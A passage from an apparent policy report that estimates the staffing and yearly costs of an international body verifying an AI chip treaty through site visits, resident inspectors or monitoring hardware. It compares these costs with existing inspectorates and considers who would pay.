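| **Total cost** | **294** | **1,542** | **511** |

The hardware design cuts the number of visiting inspectors by more than four-fifths, but it needs slightly more staff in total than the visits design because technicians replace the inspectors. If one technician could look after five sites, the hardware design would need about 500 people, but it would still cost more than visits because of the price of the limiters.

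The yearly figures don't show the money the body would need before it could begin. It would have to spend about $100 million on equipment for continuous presence, $315 million for visits, and $1.3 billion for the hardware design. If the number of racks doubled within a year, the body would need another $1 billion for limiters.

### How the totals compare with real inspectorates

The visit design costs about $325,000 per employee, close to the IAEA's $310,000 with administration included. The hardware design costs $536,000 per employee. Its best comparison is the nuclear test ban organization (CTBTO), which has a sensor network. CTBTO's *The Organization* lists over 300 staff and a 2026 budget of $139.31 million, or at most $464,000 per employee.

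The cost of visits falls within Curl's range of $50 million to $500 million a year. Monitoring hardware costs slightly more than the upper limit, and continuous presence costs three times that limit.

The IAEA spends about $14,400 for each day an inspector is in the field. If five of the seven days of each visit are on site, the visit design involves 40,000 such days a year, which would cost about $580 million at the IAEA's rate, twice the total in the table. The IAEA's inspectors spend fewer days in the field and have far more colleagues at headquarters than those in the visit design, so the middle case for visits is more likely to be too low than too high.

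The estimate fits better with the budget decision by OPCW (2025), which provides €33.2 million for verification in 2026 and approves 210 inspections of the chemical industry. That comes to at most €158,000 (about $171,000) per inspection, since some of the money pays for checks on chemical weapons and the places that made them. A visit in the middle case costs about $147,000.

### Low, middle and high cases

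The low and high cases change several inputs at once:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Visits per site a year, visit design | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Visits per site a year, hardware design | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Posts per site, continuous presence | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Analysts | 60 | 100 | 300 |
| Full cost of an ordinary post | $190,000 | $250,000 | $310,000 |
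| Full cost of an AI specialist | $350,000 | $350,000 | $900,000 |
| Other staff per manager or support employee | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Purchase price of all monitoring devices | $89 million | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Set-up of trusted data center | $155 million | $215 million | $275 million |

The low device price pays only for taps on each site's outside connections. The high price pays for a $10,000 limiter on every rack.

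| Design | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic visits | 240 staff, $89 million | 902 staff, $294 million | 4,500 staff, $1.5 billion |
| Continuous presence | 745 staff, $154 million | 6,066 staff, $1.5 billion | 24,600 staff, $7.7 billion |
| Monitoring hardware | 355 staff, $136 million | 953 staff, $511 million | 2,170 staff, $1.2 billion |

The inputs are unlikely to all turn out cheap or all turn out expensive, so a real budget should fall well inside these ranges. Still, the high case costs 50 times as much as the low case for continuous presence, but only nine times as much for hardware. A government that doesn't yet know how many sites it will have to watch takes a much bigger financial risk with continuous presence.

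Visits are the cheapest design in the low and middle cases, but monitoring hardware is cheaper in the high case. With the middle inputs, visiting all 500 sites one more time each year costs about $39 million, so hardware becomes cheaper at ten visits a year. About ten visits are also needed if the chips lack trustworthy logs, so visits stay cheaper only if the chips have them.

### Changing one input at a time

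The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input in each row, using the low and high values above. Costs are in millions of dollars a year, rounded to the nearest 10 million.

| Input changed | Periodic visits | Continuous presence | Monitoring hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 1,540 | 510 |
| Sites | 140–490 | 360–3,020 | 360–700 |
| Visits a year | 210–610 | – | 510–540 |
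| Posts per site | – | 820–2,990 | – |
| Device price | – | – | 330–710 |
| Cost of an ordinary post | 240–340 | 1,180–1,900 | 460–560 |
| Analysts | 280–350 | 1,530–1,600 | 500–570 |

The number of sites matters a great deal in every column, and most for continuous presence, where halving the sites saves almost half the money. This is a good reason for a treaty to make owners concentrate their chips in fewer buildings, as MIRI's agreement would. Concentration saves less under the hardware design, because the same chips need the same number of limiters wherever they are.

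The budget for visits depends slightly more on their frequency than on the number of sites. If negotiators agreed on 12 visits a year instead of four, the budget would double. Uncertainty about the full cost of a post changes the budget by less than 20 percent either way.

The hardware design's cost depends most on the device price, which is more uncertain than the table suggests. With $1.9 billion to $14 billion of taps on the cables between chips, the design would cost between $700 million and $3.1 billion a year. At the upper end, it would cost twice as much as keeping two inspectors at every site around the clock.

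Even 300 analysts would account for a very small share of the total cost. Only an enormous search of small buildings would change that. Cutting analysts would therefore save a verification body little money and make it less likely to find undeclared sites.

### What owners and states would pay

The totals so far assume that the verification body pays for everything in each design. Governments could move some of these costs off its budget. If data center owners had to buy the limiters, the body's budget under the hardware design would fall from $511 million to $311 million, and the owners would pay the other $200 million. If the United States and China put the inspectors stationed at data centers on their own payrolls, the body's budget for continuous presence would fall by $1.3 billion to about $250 million. Continuous presence would then look cheaper than visits, although its total cost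 would be unchanged.

Chip owners would also bear costs outside the inspectorate's budget. Twenty million H100s would cost about $620 billion at 2025 prices, so over a four-year life they would lose about $155 billion in value a year. A device that slowed every chip by 1 percent would waste about $1.6 billion of that, three times the yearly budget of the hardware design. In choosing between two devices, a slowdown of a few tenths of a percent would therefore probably matter more than a doubling of the unit price.

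Visits disrupt owners less if inspectors disturb only a few machines. If each visit took 1 percent of a site's chips out of use for five days, owners would lose about $85 million a year in total. They would also need about 190 person-years of staff time to provide one escort for each visiting inspector. If inspectors were present at all hours, keeping one escort on duty at each site would take 2,575 people.

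States would pay for intelligence, customs checks and the offices that collect declarations from companies. The calculation has no figure for these.

Existing inspectorates recover very little of their costs from those they inspect. The OPCW expects states to reimburse about €248,000 of its verification costs in 2026, or 0.3 percent of its total budget. The IAEA expects to recover about €1.5 million under its safeguards agreements, less than 1 percent of its verification budget. Nearly all the money comes from member states' regular contributions, and donations cover some of the shortfall. For 2026, the IAEA lists another €51 million of verification work and equipment that its regular budget doesn't cover.

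An AI treaty could charge chip owners instead. Spread over 20 million H100-equivalents, the middle budgets come to $15 a year per chip for visits, $26 for monitoring hardware and $77 for continuous presence. Even the most expensive design would cost only 1 percent of the about $7,750 in value that an H100 loses each year. Owners could easily afford this fee, though they might expect some influence over the inspectors they were paying for.

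If the United States and China split the bill, the body would depend heavily on both paying on time. When the OPCW adopted its latest budget, 32 member states were behind on their payments. Members owed the IAEA €48.8 million in regular contributions at the end of 2024, or 11.5 percent of what it had charged them that year. The OPCW aims to keep a reserve of €8–9 million, enough for about five or six weeks of its spending. With a proportionate reserve, the AI body in the visit design could operate for less than three months after one of its two funders stopped paying.
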